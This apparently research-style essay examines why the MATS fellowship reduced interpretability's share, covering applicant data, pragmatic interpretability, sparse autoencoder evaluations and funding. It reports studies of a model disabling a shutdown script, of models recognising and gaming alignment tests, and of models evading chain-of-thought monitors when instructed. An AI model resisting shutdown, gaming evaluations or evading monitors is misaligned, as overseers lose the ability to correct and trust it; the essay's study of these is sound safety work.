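The track's streams did change between May and August 2026, although MATS listed eight each time. Three continued, on checking compliance with AI agreements, military escalation and dangerous capabilities. Those dropped included one on the design of federal insurance against AI disasters and one on coordination between China and the West. The new streams' topics included data center inspections, auditing, and how Congress can oversee an executive branch that uses powerful AI.

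MATS did not say how many fellows each stream would take, so it's unclear from the lists whether governance gained places. The track is also loosely defined. One stream in May drew on law and game theory to develop rules for supervising AI systems, in a setting its description called engineering-heavy. It could have counted as oversight under the old categories. Most of the change in track names therefore looks like relabeling, though governance may have gained a few places.

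The change in whom MATS invites to apply is clearer. For the same track, it now seeks people from law, economics, political science, history and journalism, among other fields, and says that prior AI safety experience is helpful but not required. This partly answers Akash's complaint about selection, because the 2024 description of an ideal candidate would have put off many of these applicants. The number of places open to them still depends on how many MATS gives its governance mentors.

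## The case for keeping interpretability large

Interpretability was the most popular subject at MATS when the organizers decided to shrink its share. In the 2024 discussion where he gave the planned figures, Kidd posted a chart showing that it drew the most interest among both 1,331 applicants and 54 potential mentors. He expected it to remain the largest research area that summer even with a 35% share. A defender of the old share could say that the organizers were overruling the people who would do the research.

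### What applicants and mentors wanted

Demand from applicants is some reason to offer interpretability places. When more good people compete for each place, the last person admitted is likely to be better, and people tend to work harder on a subject they chose. MATS also trusts mentors to judge who can contribute to their projects, so it would be odd to ignore the mentors' choice of subject.

The mentors' interests are a poor guide to whether the field needed more interpretability researchers. Nearly everyone who offers to supervise interpretability already works on it, so the chart mostly showed how many interpretability researchers had time to mentor.

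Applicants' interests have a similar problem. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Nanda called mechanistic interpretability "a bit of a nerd snipe", meaning a puzzle that technical people find hard to resist whether or not it matters. He thought it also had better teaching materials than newer areas such as control and model organisms. Wiblin added in his summary that beginners need less computing power for it than for most machine-learning research. Good tutorials and low computing needs don't make the results more valuable, but they do help someone finish a project in three months, so a short fellowship has some reason to favor a subject that offers both.

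By summer 2026, interest was spread more evenly. *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, one of the unsigned analyses of that summer's MATS applications, groups streams by subject and counts the people who applied to each group after central screening. The counts exclude Nanda's stream, which selects separately, and include one stream under both interpretability and control.

| Subject | Streams | Applicants | Applicants ranked by at least one stream |
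|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 8 | 604 | 41 (6.8%) |
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 11 | 699 | 60 (8.6%) |
| Control and oversight | 13 | 627 | 59 (9.4%) |

Interpretability no longer had the most applicants, although it still had the most per stream, with about 76, compared with 64 for capability evaluations and 48 for control and oversight. Only 804 people reached this stage, according to *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, so at least 499 of the 604 interpretability applicants must also have applied to a capability evaluations stream. Applications don't show which stream people preferred, and interpretability's total would be higher with Nanda's applicants included. Still, most of the interpretability applicants were willing to work on something else, which weakens the complaint that giving interpretability a smaller share of places overrules them.

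### Jobs for interpretability fellows

In defending the fellows' career preferences in 2024, Nanda also defended their training. He called Anthropic's interpretability team "clearly a fantastic option" and his own at Google DeepMind a decent one, and he listed OpenAI, Apollo Research and several academic labs as other options. He also argued more broadly for working at the large companies, because whoever builds AI that can match people across most kinds of work will need an excellent alignment team, and some alignment work requires direct access to a company's best models.

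Nanda's record gives this some support. In the three years to August 2025, he mentored about 50 junior researchers. By then, seven of his former fellows were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies, and two more led research teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. He chose these successes to mention while advertising for applicants. He had also picked his fellows through a demanding competition, and many of them would probably have found good jobs without him. The record shows that strong interpretability fellows could find work, but not how many posts were unfilled for lack of trained people.

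### How Nanda's aims changed

Nanda once hoped that researchers would completely reverse-engineer AI models, much as a programmer might recover the source code from a finished program. They could then check that a model had no plan to deceive its users. By the time of Wiblin's interview, he no longer saw a way to reach that level of understanding. Models are too complex and messy, and the deception could be in whatever part researchers had not understood. He didn't expect any other approach to provide guarantees either. He wanted developers to layer several imperfect safeguards, including interpretability.

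Wiblin summarized this as a move from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". That doesn't necessarily make the field less worth joining, because a 5% chance of a benefit worth 100 has the same expected value as a 50% chance of a benefit worth 10. Nanda said he was not sure the expected value of entering the field was much lower than he had thought a few years earlier.

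Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, are a good example of a medium-sized benefit. In one set of experiments, probes identified harmful requests with 99.9% accuracy, even when the wording got past the model's usual refusals. A probe uses little enough compute to run on every request, whereas having a second language model read each one might take 100 times as much.

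Even with 99.9% accuracy, a probe can flag more harmless requests than harmful ones when harmful requests are rare. Suppose that one request in 10,000 is harmful and the probe makes mistakes equally often on harmful and harmless requests. Out of a million requests, it would catch nearly all of the 100 harmful ones but also flag about 1,000 harmless ones. A developer could then pass the roughly 1,100 flagged requests to a slower and more expensive check, so the probe works well as one layer among several.

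#### Choosing projects by their use

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues turned these views into a way of choosing projects. Researchers start from a problem that matters for the safety of future systems, which the team calls a "North Star". They then choose a "proxy task", a measurable task on today's models where success would count as progress on the larger problem. For example, researchers who want to catch future models hiding their goals might try to uncover a goal that colleagues have secretly trained into a current model. They try the simplest methods first and normally drop an idea if it shows no promise after about two weeks.

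The team's study of shutdown resistance shows how far this can lead from a model's internals. Researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro solve a series of math problems and warned it that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan, a member of the team, read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. He found that the model was confused and had treated the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing the problems it had been told to solve. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They ended the project there without examining any activations. Nanda told Wiblin this was "slightly embarrassing for the fancy mech interp techniques".

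Nanda and colleagues accept that their program is broader than mechanistic interpretability. They argue that people trained in the field have skills and tools that carry over to many safety problems. This is a good reason to admit such people, but a weaker reason to reserve places for studying model internals, because a fellow in a pragmatic stream may spend the fellowship on a question that would fit just as well under evaluations.

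#### Critics who wanted more ambition

Some readers thought Nanda's team had given up too much. One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that nobody can predict what the most important discoveries will be good for. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would change the world, and a rule favoring work expected to be useful within ten years might have stopped them. Another commenter replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, an essay attacking the approach, adds that interpretability projects take extra effort because they work with a model's internals, but have to compete with methods that don't. Projects survive by winning this competition, whether or not they help anyone understand the model.

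Nanda and colleagues partly concede the point. They disagreed among themselves about how much undirected research the field needs, but they want some of it to continue. They expect researchers to do too much of it by default, because the work is enjoyable.

A fellowship of about three months is better suited to projects that give quick feedback, though fellows who win an extension can attempt something slower. MATS still supports more ambitious interpretability work. According to its page on Lee Sharkey, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, he leads a London stream and his team develops ways to break a network's parameters into simpler parts.

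### Inside Nanda's stream

In August 2025 Nanda invited applications for a round that would end in the spring of 2026. Applicants spent about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and sent him a report on what they learned. He planned to admit about 32 people to a paid five-week online phase. They would study and try small projects part time for three weeks, then work full time in pairs on a two-week research sprint. About eight of them, chosen largely for their work in the sprint, would then spend 12 weeks in Berkeley writing papers in pairs, and Nanda would give each pair an hour and a half a week.

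The projects had changed since the winter of 2023-24, though the format was nearly the same. In the earlier round, trainees attended lectures on sparse autoencoders, read papers that reverse-engineer small models, and discussed the question "Is Mech Interp Useful?"

By 2025 Nanda was telling applicants that he was fairly pessimistic about completely reverse-engineering models. He now preferred what he called model biology, which studies a model's high-level properties, and applied interpretability, which has to accomplish something useful. He would still consider basic science but held it to a higher standard. MATS says his 2026 fellows might, for example, detect deception, find out why a model did something worrying, or stop models from realizing that they are being tested. Arthur Conmy, a former fellow who now works for Nanda, has a separate stream that compares interpretability techniques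 with simpler alternatives.

Nanda's online phase also supplies people to other MATS mentors. In the eighth cohort, five people who did not get one of his research places found mentors this way, and he helped eight to ten turn their sprints into papers.

Nanda also takes chances on people whom the program's general screening would reject. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?*, another of the unsigned analyses, covers 14 people in his selection process who had failed MATS's central scoring in 2026, most by a clear margin. At least one stream, possibly Nanda's own, ranked eight of them. Nobody can say whether Nanda's judgment was more accurate than the central score until they have done the research.

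### When written reasoning stops being reliable

Nanda's team could explain the shutdown resistance easily because the model's written reasoning was informative. If such reasoning stopped being informative, researchers would have more need to look inside the model. Nanda told Wiblin that being able to read a model's chain of thought was very convenient but also "very fragile".

Some of the weaknesses were already visible in 2025. Nanda described work in which models gave contradictory answers when researchers reversed the order of a comparison, such as whether magnesium or aluminum has the higher atomic number. The models wrote a plausible justification each time and never mentioned the order. OpenAI researchers trained a model so that its chain of thought no longer contained plans to cheat on programming tasks, but the model still cheated often.

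OpenAI reported a further decline with GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it began releasing in September 2026. Its model card describes a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought [CoT] monitorability", according to the technology news site The Stack. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions.

Most of that evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to evade monitoring, so it shows what Astra can do when instructed, not what it tends to do. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But monitoring is meant to catch the rare model that conceals what it is doing, and the tests suggest that monitoring has become less dependable for this.

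OpenAI concluded that developers need ways to audit a model's alignment "beyond examining the model's chain of thought". Interpretability is an obvious candidate, but better behavioral tests would also qualify. An unreliable chain of thought also makes control research more valuable, because many of its safeguards work whether or not anyone can read the model's reasoning. This unreliability is therefore a reason to expand several research areas, including those that gained when MATS reduced interpretability's share.

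#### Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Researchers at Anthropic have shown that studying a model's internals can help when other evidence fails. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the company ran its existing alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behavior had dropped to 0%. Nanda and colleagues explain that the model had become much better at recognizing tests and was deliberately choosing the most ethical action to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic then found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to awareness of being tested. When the team subtracted this direction as the model ran, a technique called steering, misaligned behavior appeared in about 8% of cases.

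This is a strong example for interpretability, because the original score would have misled anyone who looked only at the model's behavior in the tests. But the 8% comes from a model whose activations researchers had altered, and subtracting the direction only partly removed the awareness, so the rate in ordinary use could be higher or lower. Lindsey's team also needed access to the activations of an unreleased model, which supports Nanda's 2024 point that some of this work has to happen inside the companies.

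Steering was a simple technique. In a 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda emphasized that it had worked better than more complex methods, including sparse autoencoders. A newcomer could learn steering during a fellowship, but evaluations and control researchers could learn it too.

Nanda expects models to have more trouble disguising their internals than their written reasoning. He told Wiblin that someone planning an escape would find it much harder to fool a good brain scan than a guard reading their notebook. He thought evasion was possible but very difficult, partly because models get little feedback on whether they have succeeded. Developers could lose this advantage by training a model until a deception probe stopped reacting, since the model might learn to represent deception differently. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that tools that describe a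 model's activations in words may report thoughts the model never had.

### Goodfire's fellowship

Companies have begun to pay for interpretability training themselves. Goodfire (2025), based in San Francisco, announced a fellowship devoted entirely to interpretability for that fall. It planned to take several research fellows and research engineering fellows for three months of full-time work in its office, each paired with a senior researcher. Each fellow was expected to produce a paper, a product or a piece of infrastructure by the end, and the best could move into permanent research jobs. Applicants did not need a background in interpretability if they had deep experience in a related field. An undated Goodfire job advertisement describes a shorter version for people early in their careers, which lasts one to two months and can also lead to a full-time job.

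Goodfire's fellowship supports the claim that people trained in interpretability can find jobs, because the company hopes to hire its fellows and so presumably has work for them. Some of that work is only loosely connected with AI safety. Goodfire's research directions include using interpretability to make scientific discoveries from models trained on genetic data, and studying how language models memorize text and how to train models that are easier to interpret.

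Goodfire's program also gives MATS a reason to limit its interpretability places, much like the reason Kidd gave for keeping governance small. If companies will pay to train interpretability researchers, a charity can use its places for subjects that nobody else is funding. But Goodfire's several places a year would replace only a small part of what MATS provides, and the company will naturally choose projects that suit its business.

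### The value of one more trainee

Most of the case for a large share concerns how useful interpretability is, but an organizer filling the last place in a cohort needs to know whether one more fellow would add more in interpretability or in another area, such as control or evaluations. Nanda, the best-known mentor in the field, thinks the other areas often benefit more. He told Wiblin that anyone trying to allocate people efficiently should expect mechanistic interpretability to be oversubscribed, and that someone with no strong preference "should probably go to a more neglected subfield". His remarks are more credible because he made them while recruiting for his own stream.

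Mentors were scarce in early 2024, but adding an interpretability mentor now means turning away a researcher who wants to supervise fellows in another subject. MATS received 115 mentor applications for Summer 2025, up from 87 the round before.

Nanda replies to his own objection that people are less interchangeable than this reasoning assumes. He thinks he would be much less effective in another area, even setting aside what he has learned about interpretability, because he enjoys its problems and quick feedback. The 2026 applications offer some support. According to *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, applicants whose mathematics score was one standard deviation higher had about 3.2 times the odds of being ranked by an interpretability stream, other scores being equal. The figure was about 1.2 for control and oversight and 0.9 for capability evaluations. A strong mathematician may therefore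 be more valuable in interpretability than anywhere else in the program.

These figures describe what mentors look for, which may differ from what makes a good researcher. Nanda, whose stream the figures exclude, says the work requires little mathematics beyond basic linear algebra and good intuition. *MATS fellow selection* finds that application materials explain at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' later ratings of their fellows. Organizers should therefore be cautious about claiming to know which applicants would do badly in another subject.

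How crowded the field looks also depends on how it is defined. Nanda estimates that a couple of hundred people work on mechanistic interpretability. Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people work on pragmatic interpretability. If both figures are roughly right, a new fellow who looks for signs of deception in current models joins a less crowded area than one who takes apart small models.

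The case for interpretability is strongest for applicants who are unusually well suited to it and want to work on practical safety problems, and much weaker for the many who would be equally happy working on control or evaluations. MATS could find out how large each group is by asking applicants to rank subjects as well as streams, and comparing the later work of fellows who got their first choice with the work of those who did not.

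## Whether disappointing sparse autoencoder results caused the change

Many interpretability researchers lost confidence in sparse autoencoders in early 2025, after simpler methods did better in careful tests. By then MATS had announced a smaller share for interpretability and chosen the mentors for two more cohorts, so the results can't have started the change. They may have influenced later choices of mentors, and they did affect what interpretability researchers work on.

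### How a sparse autoencoder works

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers want to know which concepts each list contains, but a single number often responds to several unrelated concepts. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the model represents more concepts than a list has numbers, so each concept has its own direction in the space of possible activations. Under this hypothesis, each activation is the sum of a few of these directions.

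Researchers train an SAE to find these directions. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, describe its two parts. An encoder turns an activation *x* into a longer list *z* of feature values, and a decoder tries to rebuild *x* from *z*. In simplified notation:

z = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Dz + c

Training sets the matrices E and D and the constants b and c. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature can be completely off. Each column of D is the direction that belongs to one feature. Training looks for the settings that give the lowest average value of this loss:

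loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first part of the loss is the squared difference between the activation and its reconstruction. The second part is a penalty for using features, and researchers set its weight with λ. Without the penalty, an SAE could use thousands of features for every word, and none would need to mean anything.

For example, suppose an activation is *x* = (3, 4) and an SAE has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Ignoring the constants, the SAE can rebuild *x* exactly by giving the first two features values of 3 and 4, or the third a value of 5. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.7 for using two features and 0.5 for using one, so training favors the single feature.

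The loss falls further if the third feature's value drops from 5 to 4.95, because the penalty falls by 0.005 while the squared error rises by only 0.0025. The SAE therefore gives the feature it has found a value slightly below the true one. With λ = 10, the loss is lowest when every feature is off and the SAE reconstructs nothing.

Many newer SAEs use a design called TopK, which drops the penalty and keeps only the K largest feature values. If the encoder scored the example's three features 3, 4 and 5, a TopK SAE with K = 1 would keep the 5 and set the others to zero.

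Real SAEs are much larger. A typical one for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, has 73,728 features, or 32 for each number in the activation. To interpret a feature, researchers collect the texts that give it the highest values and ask a language model what those texts have in common. One feature responded to mentions of the Byzantine Empire in English, French and Spanish. Anthropic found another for the Golden Gate Bridge and, by increasing its value, made a chatbot that mentioned the bridge in every answer.

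### Why newcomers took them up

The most ambitious hope was that SAEs would produce a complete and accurate list of the concepts inside a model. A developer could then check the list for anything dangerous. The developer wouldn't need to know in advance what to look for, because an SAE learns its features without labeled examples.

SAE research also suited people with little time. A newcomer could change the penalty or the encoder, train a new SAE and see whether it reconstructed activations better with the same number of active features. Training could take about 12 hours on a single graphics processor. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) lists eight SAE designs that came out between October 2023 and December 2024. Researchers had also released large sets of trained SAEs, and the website Neuronpedia let anyone look up what the SAEs' features respond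 to.

A participant in the 2023 MATS program recalled that sparse autoencoders were "just being 'discovered'" at the time and that someone in the program was working on them.

Nobody knows the true list of concepts in a language model, so researchers could not check an SAE's features against it. They instead measured reconstruction error, which is easy to compute but can improve without making the features more useful. Kantamneni and Engels, working at MATS with Nanda as senior author, tested whether SAEs helped with a practical task.

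### The test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether probes work better on SAE features than on a model's raw activations. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page. They trained some probes on Gemma-2-9B's raw activations and others on only the 16 or 128 SAE features that differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples.

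They expected ordinary probes to do better when there was plenty of clean data, because an SAE loses some information. They thought SAEs might have the advantage in harder conditions, where a probe with few meaningful features to choose from would be less likely to learn an accidental pattern. They tested four such conditions:

- very few training examples, down to two;
- many more examples of one answer than the other;
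- wrong labels, on up to half of the examples;
- test examples that differed from the training examples, for instance because they were in another language.

In the tests with scarce or unbalanced data, the researchers checked whether having SAEs available would help someone choosing a method. They selected the best of five ordinary methods on validation data and measured its accuracy on separate test data, then repeated the selection with SAE probes added to the options. Adding SAE probes did not improve accuracy on average, even though the procedure picked an SAE probe for as many as 40 of the datasets. With wrong labels or shifted test data, the validation data would have been misleading, so they compared an SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard classifier. The SAE probe did worse on average in both cases.

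A feature can have a convincing description and still fail. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that responded to "living room" and used it to detect that phrase in English sentences. It scored 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. When they translated the sentences into French, the score fell to 0.64, because the feature responded to the English words rather than the broader concept.

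An earlier Anthropic experiment had found a small advantage for SAE probes that used every word of a text instead of only the last. Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their datasets, and the SAE probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they also gave the ordinary probes a good way of combining information from all the words, the SAE win rate dropped to 8.7%, so most of the apparent gain had come from comparing the SAE probes with weaker ordinary ones.

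SAEs did better at finding mistakes in datasets. One feature seemed to respond to bad grammar, and it led the researchers to sentences that a well-known dataset had wrongly labeled as grammatical. They later found that logistic regression could also identify such sentences, although the SAE feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabeled examples. The researchers call the study a single data point and say that even a perfect set of features might give probes only a small advantage.

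### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result on a task closer to safety work. They trained probes to detect harmful requests. The training set included jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into complying, and harmless requests that looked dangerous, such as one asking how many words a harmful instruction contained. They then tested the probes on requests from other datasets, with jailbreaks and dangerous-looking harmless requests that had not been in the training set.

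A linear probe on the model's activations scored over 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests, on the same 0.5-to-1 scale. A single SAE feature could not fit even the training data well. A combination of about 20 features fit the training data and did well on new examples of the familiar kind, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar requests. Smith and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought a few meaningful features would be less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

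They also checked whether the gap arose because their SAEs were a poor match for conversations. Further training on chat data closed about half of it. Part of the rest came from information the SAEs had lost. Linear probes did worse on the reconstructed activations than on the originals, and the drop in performance was much larger for unfamiliar requests.

The team lowered the priority of fundamental SAE research and turned to comparing models before and after training, studying model organisms of deception, and interpreting models that reason in writing. Smith and colleagues also speculated that the field had put too much effort into SAEs, though they still thought some people should work on them.

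SAEs had helped the researchers find a flaw in their dataset. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating harmful from harmless requests, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers corrected the dataset, which made the test fairer but also helped the linear probes, which could no longer learn the same accidental pattern.

#### Whether probing is a fair test

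Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected that the experiment did not show whether SAEs find a model's concepts. He argued that even with a perfect SAE, a probe restricted to a few features might generalize no better than an ordinary one. "Harmful intent" is a category people defined when labeling the data, and the model may have no single concept that matches it.

Another commenter compared this to a general commanding foreign troops whose idea of honor differs slightly from the general's. Understanding the troops' idea would help the general predict their actions, but would be a poor way to measure honor as the general understands it. The commenter suggested testing whether SAEs help predict the model's own behavior, such as whether it is about to refuse a request.

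Marks's objection weakens the conclusion that SAEs fail to find real concepts. It matters less to anyone who wanted to use SAEs to detect harmful requests, because the linear probe detected them better, whatever the reason. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the experiment was only part of the case, since other practical tests had also failed, SAEs had many technical faults, and their few successes seemed contrived or were limited to discovery. Smith and colleagues likewise called their result disheartening but not enough on its own to justify the change of direction.

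### Random features that score almost as well

Later work raised doubts about how researchers judge SAEs. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, so they could compare the features an SAE found with the true ones.

In the more realistic version, some features were common and others appeared as rarely as once in 300,000 samples. Four SAE designs each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every feature was equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them, but a related design, BatchTopK, closely matched 3 of the 3,200.

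The difference between the designs shows that low recovery is not inevitable. But even TopK missed most of the features in the realistic version, and rare features were the hardest to find. This would be a serious problem for a safety researcher trying to detect deception in a model that seldom planned it.

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real language models while holding part of each SAE at or near random values. These versions should have done much worse if the usual scores measured whether an SAE had learned real features, but the differences were small.

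| Measure | Fully trained SAEs | Partly random SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Targeted edits to the model | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Some of the partly random SAEs still had room to learn. In one version, training could move each direction as long as its cosine similarity with its random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above, which allows a similarity of up to 0.6 with any direction at right angles to the starting point. The experiment shows that good scores on these measures are weak evidence that trained SAEs have found the model's real features, but it doesn't show that they learn nothing.

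### Discovering concepts nobody has specified

Peng and colleagues argue that most of the negative results come from using SAEs for the wrong task. In the probing tests, researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect. The concept was also known in another large evaluation, by Wu and colleagues, where prompting a model to mention a concept worked better than turning up the matching SAE feature. Many methods work well for acting on a known concept, but far fewer can produce a list of candidates when nobody knows which concept matters.

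In one example, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on news headlines, selected the features that predicted how many readers engaged with each headline, and had a language model describe those features. The descriptions served as hypotheses about what attracts readers. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those produced by other methods, including asking a language model directly.

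Another example comes from Anthropic's study of how a model writes rhymes. After a line ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active before the model began the next line, which ended in "rabbit". The model seemed to have planned the rhyme, and the researchers confirmed this by intervening on its computations. It would have been hard to think of testing for that feature beforehand.

The approach can also help with safety. Researchers used SAEs to look for patterns in the kind of human preference data that companies use to train chatbots, and found that people often preferred toxic answers.

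A wrong description does less damage in discovery, because researchers can check the idea without the SAE. Someone who suspects that headlines about protests attract readers can label the headlines and count the readers each kind gets. Korznikov and colleagues' results are less damaging to discovery than to the hope of a complete list of concepts, because checking can catch a false discovery but can't reveal a rare concept that the SAE missed.

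Researchers also have alternatives to SAEs for discovery. Kantamneni and colleagues used ordinary probes to reproduce several discoveries made with SAEs. Marks reported that searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative in an exercise where researchers looked for a model's hidden goal. Peng and colleagues make a good case for keeping SAEs as one tool among others, but a weaker case for making them the center of a research field. They acknowledge that someone who thinks the most important problems involve known concepts would not be persuaded to do more SAE research.

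### The order of events

The main negative results came too late to explain MATS's first cuts.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | MATS announces that it will reduce interpretability's share |
| September and October 2024 | Two early papers report negative SAE results |
| By early January 2025 | MATS has chosen its Winter 2024-25 mentors |
| February 2025 | Kantamneni and colleagues publish their tests |
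| March 2025 | Smith and colleagues announce DeepMind's change of priorities |
| February 2026 | Korznikov and colleagues publish their comparison with random features |

Enthusiasm for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) was still growing in May 2024. Five of the eight SAE designs that Kantamneni and colleagues list came out after MATS announced the cut. Rocket and colleagues do not mention SAEs in the passage announcing it.

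The choice of mentors for Winter 2024-25 is slightly harder to judge because of the two papers from that autumn. One found that SAE features were worse than a model's own neurons at separating facts about geography. The other found that SAEs were less effective than existing methods at removing knowledge about biological weapons. Kantamneni and colleagues knew of no other papers showing that SAEs failed to help with practical tasks. An advisor who rated mentors for MATS could have read both papers, or heard about unpublished failures from colleagues.

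Disappointing sparse autoencoder (SAE) results probably had little effect on the ratings. Nanda, one of the advisors, co-authored work on a new SAE design, Matryoshka, that came out in December 2024, less than three weeks before the cohort began. He and his colleagues were still trying to fix the technique. MATS also does not mention SAEs in its account of how it chose the mentors. Interpretability's share had already fallen to 23%, from 44% a year earlier, before the best-known negative results appeared.

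The results could have affected the choice of mentors from Summer 2025 onwards. The ten advisors MATS has named for Winter 2024-25 also advised on the Summer 2025 cohort, and Nanda's team had changed direction by March. But the case for such an effect rests on timing and plausibility, and no statement from an organizer or funder supports it. Kidd's remark in 2026 that there was "plenty of room" for ambitious interpretability counts somewhat against it. Better evidence would be an advisor saying that the SAE results had lowered their ratings, or figures showing that ratings for SAE researchers fell after March 2025 while those for other interpretability researchers held steady.

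### Segerie's earlier critique

Doubts about interpretability itself were older. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) argued that whatever people want to achieve with interpretability, they can probably achieve better without it, especially preventing models from deceiving their developers. He also thought that too many junior researchers were working on interpretability, and recommended other work, including demonstrations of dangerous behavior and technical work for governance. Nine months later, MATS made a similar complaint that mechanistic interpretability was over-represented.

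People close to MATS knew the essay, and the MATS organizers had probably come across it too. Segerie thanks Nanda for feedback on it, as well as a user called scasper, presumably Stephen Casper, who mentored at MATS that winter. In September 2023 Segerie debated interpretability in public with Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at Apollo Research. According to the transcript, *Charbel-Raphaël and Lucius discuss Interpretability*, the host said the essay had "sparked a lot of discussion in the community".

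It is unclear whether Segerie's essay persuaded the organizers. It appeared on August 17, 2023, and the interpretability-heavy Winter 2023-24 cohort began the following January. If the essay changed their minds, it did so too late to reduce interpretability's share of that cohort. They may instead have noticed the imbalance once they saw the fellows' work. Rocket and colleagues do not cite Segerie when they announce the reduction, and they did not adopt his strongest claim, since they still planned to make interpretability the largest research area.

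Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, rejected Segerie's reasoning in a comment on the essay. Like the later critics of pragmatic interpretability, he thought it was too hard to predict what a breakthrough would make possible.

Even if Segerie influenced MATS, disappointment with SAEs would not have been the reason. He published before the SAE boom, and SAEs later made him more hopeful about interpretability because they worked better than he expected. He was also pleased that MATS and ARENA had diversified what they taught.

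### Fewer places or different projects

There is much better evidence that disappointing sparse autoencoder (SAE) results changed interpretability fellows' projects than that they led programs to offer fewer interpretability places. Smith and colleagues gave their results as one reason for moving to other interpretability projects. Several members of that team, including Nanda, supervise MATS fellows, and Nanda's stream changed its projects in the same period. If a mentor replaces an SAE project with a study of how a model conceals its goals, the program still has the same number of interpretability fellows.

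Teaching elsewhere has changed similarly. MAIA, a student group at MIT, covers interpretability and evaluations in *Week 6* of its AI safety course. The learning objectives cover attribution graphs, linear probes and "natural language autoencoders", which describe a model's activations in words. The course lists the best-known SAE papers as further reading and Segerie's essay as recommended reading. MAIA gives no reason for this, and a course may drop older papers simply because newer ones exist.

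Some of the new projects still use SAE methods. Anthropic's researchers draw attribution graphs using a close relative of the SAE, which predicts the output of a later layer of the model instead of reconstructing the activation it is given. Peng and colleagues count this as part of the same family of methods. The DeepMind team was pessimistic about the whole family, but one team member praised the attribution graphs as a way to generate hypotheses.

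How much the negative results should affect the number of places depends on whether they are evidence against interpretability as a whole or mainly against SAEs. Marks argued that when a simple method outside interpretability beats an SAE, researchers should usually become less optimistic about the whole field, because the task did not require interpretability. If another interpretability method wins, the result counts mainly against SAEs. He classed most linear probes as outside interpretability, arguing that people who use one as a classifier learn nothing about how the model works. But MATS's interpretability mentors often use probes, and under a broader definition that includes them, experiments in which probes beat SAEs show one interpretability method beating another. The results give organizers who accept Marks's definition some reason to cut places, but those who prefer the broader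 one have a reason to look for mentors with different projects.

The results could also have reduced interpretability's share without any decision by the organizers. One researcher who had worked on DeepMind's early experiments wrote that he had become less optimistic about interpretability in general and now did little mechanistic work, and worked on model internals and evaluations instead. If enough mentors moved into evaluations, a program could accept the same people as before and still have fewer interpretability fellows.

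## How much the funders shaped the change

MATS gets nearly all of its money from one source. According to MATS's *Financial Transparency*, $20.0 million (96%) of the about $20.9 million in cash it received in 2025 came from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Coefficient Giving's recommendation. Coefficient Giving was formerly called Open Philanthropy (notes to Into AI Safety's *Scaling AI Safety Through Mentorship w/ Dr. Ryan Kidd*).

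A funder that large could change what MATS fellows work on, and Kidd has said that he tried to work out how Open Philanthropy made its decisions. But nothing in the grant descriptions or his accounts shows that Open Philanthropy asked for less interpretability.

### Who paid for MATS

The other donors gave much less. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on the long-term future, gave $289,000 in July 2025. Gifts through Manifund, a website where donors fund individual projects, came to $10,400 that year. MATS has thanked the Long-Term Future Fund for its support in 2024, though the fund does not appear by name in the list of gifts.

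The only support MATS lists for 2026 is access to OpenAI's ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, worth about $120,000. Coefficient Giving may have paid for some of 2026 in advance, since its July 2025 gift of $11.8 million was nearly twice the total cash MATS lists for 2024.

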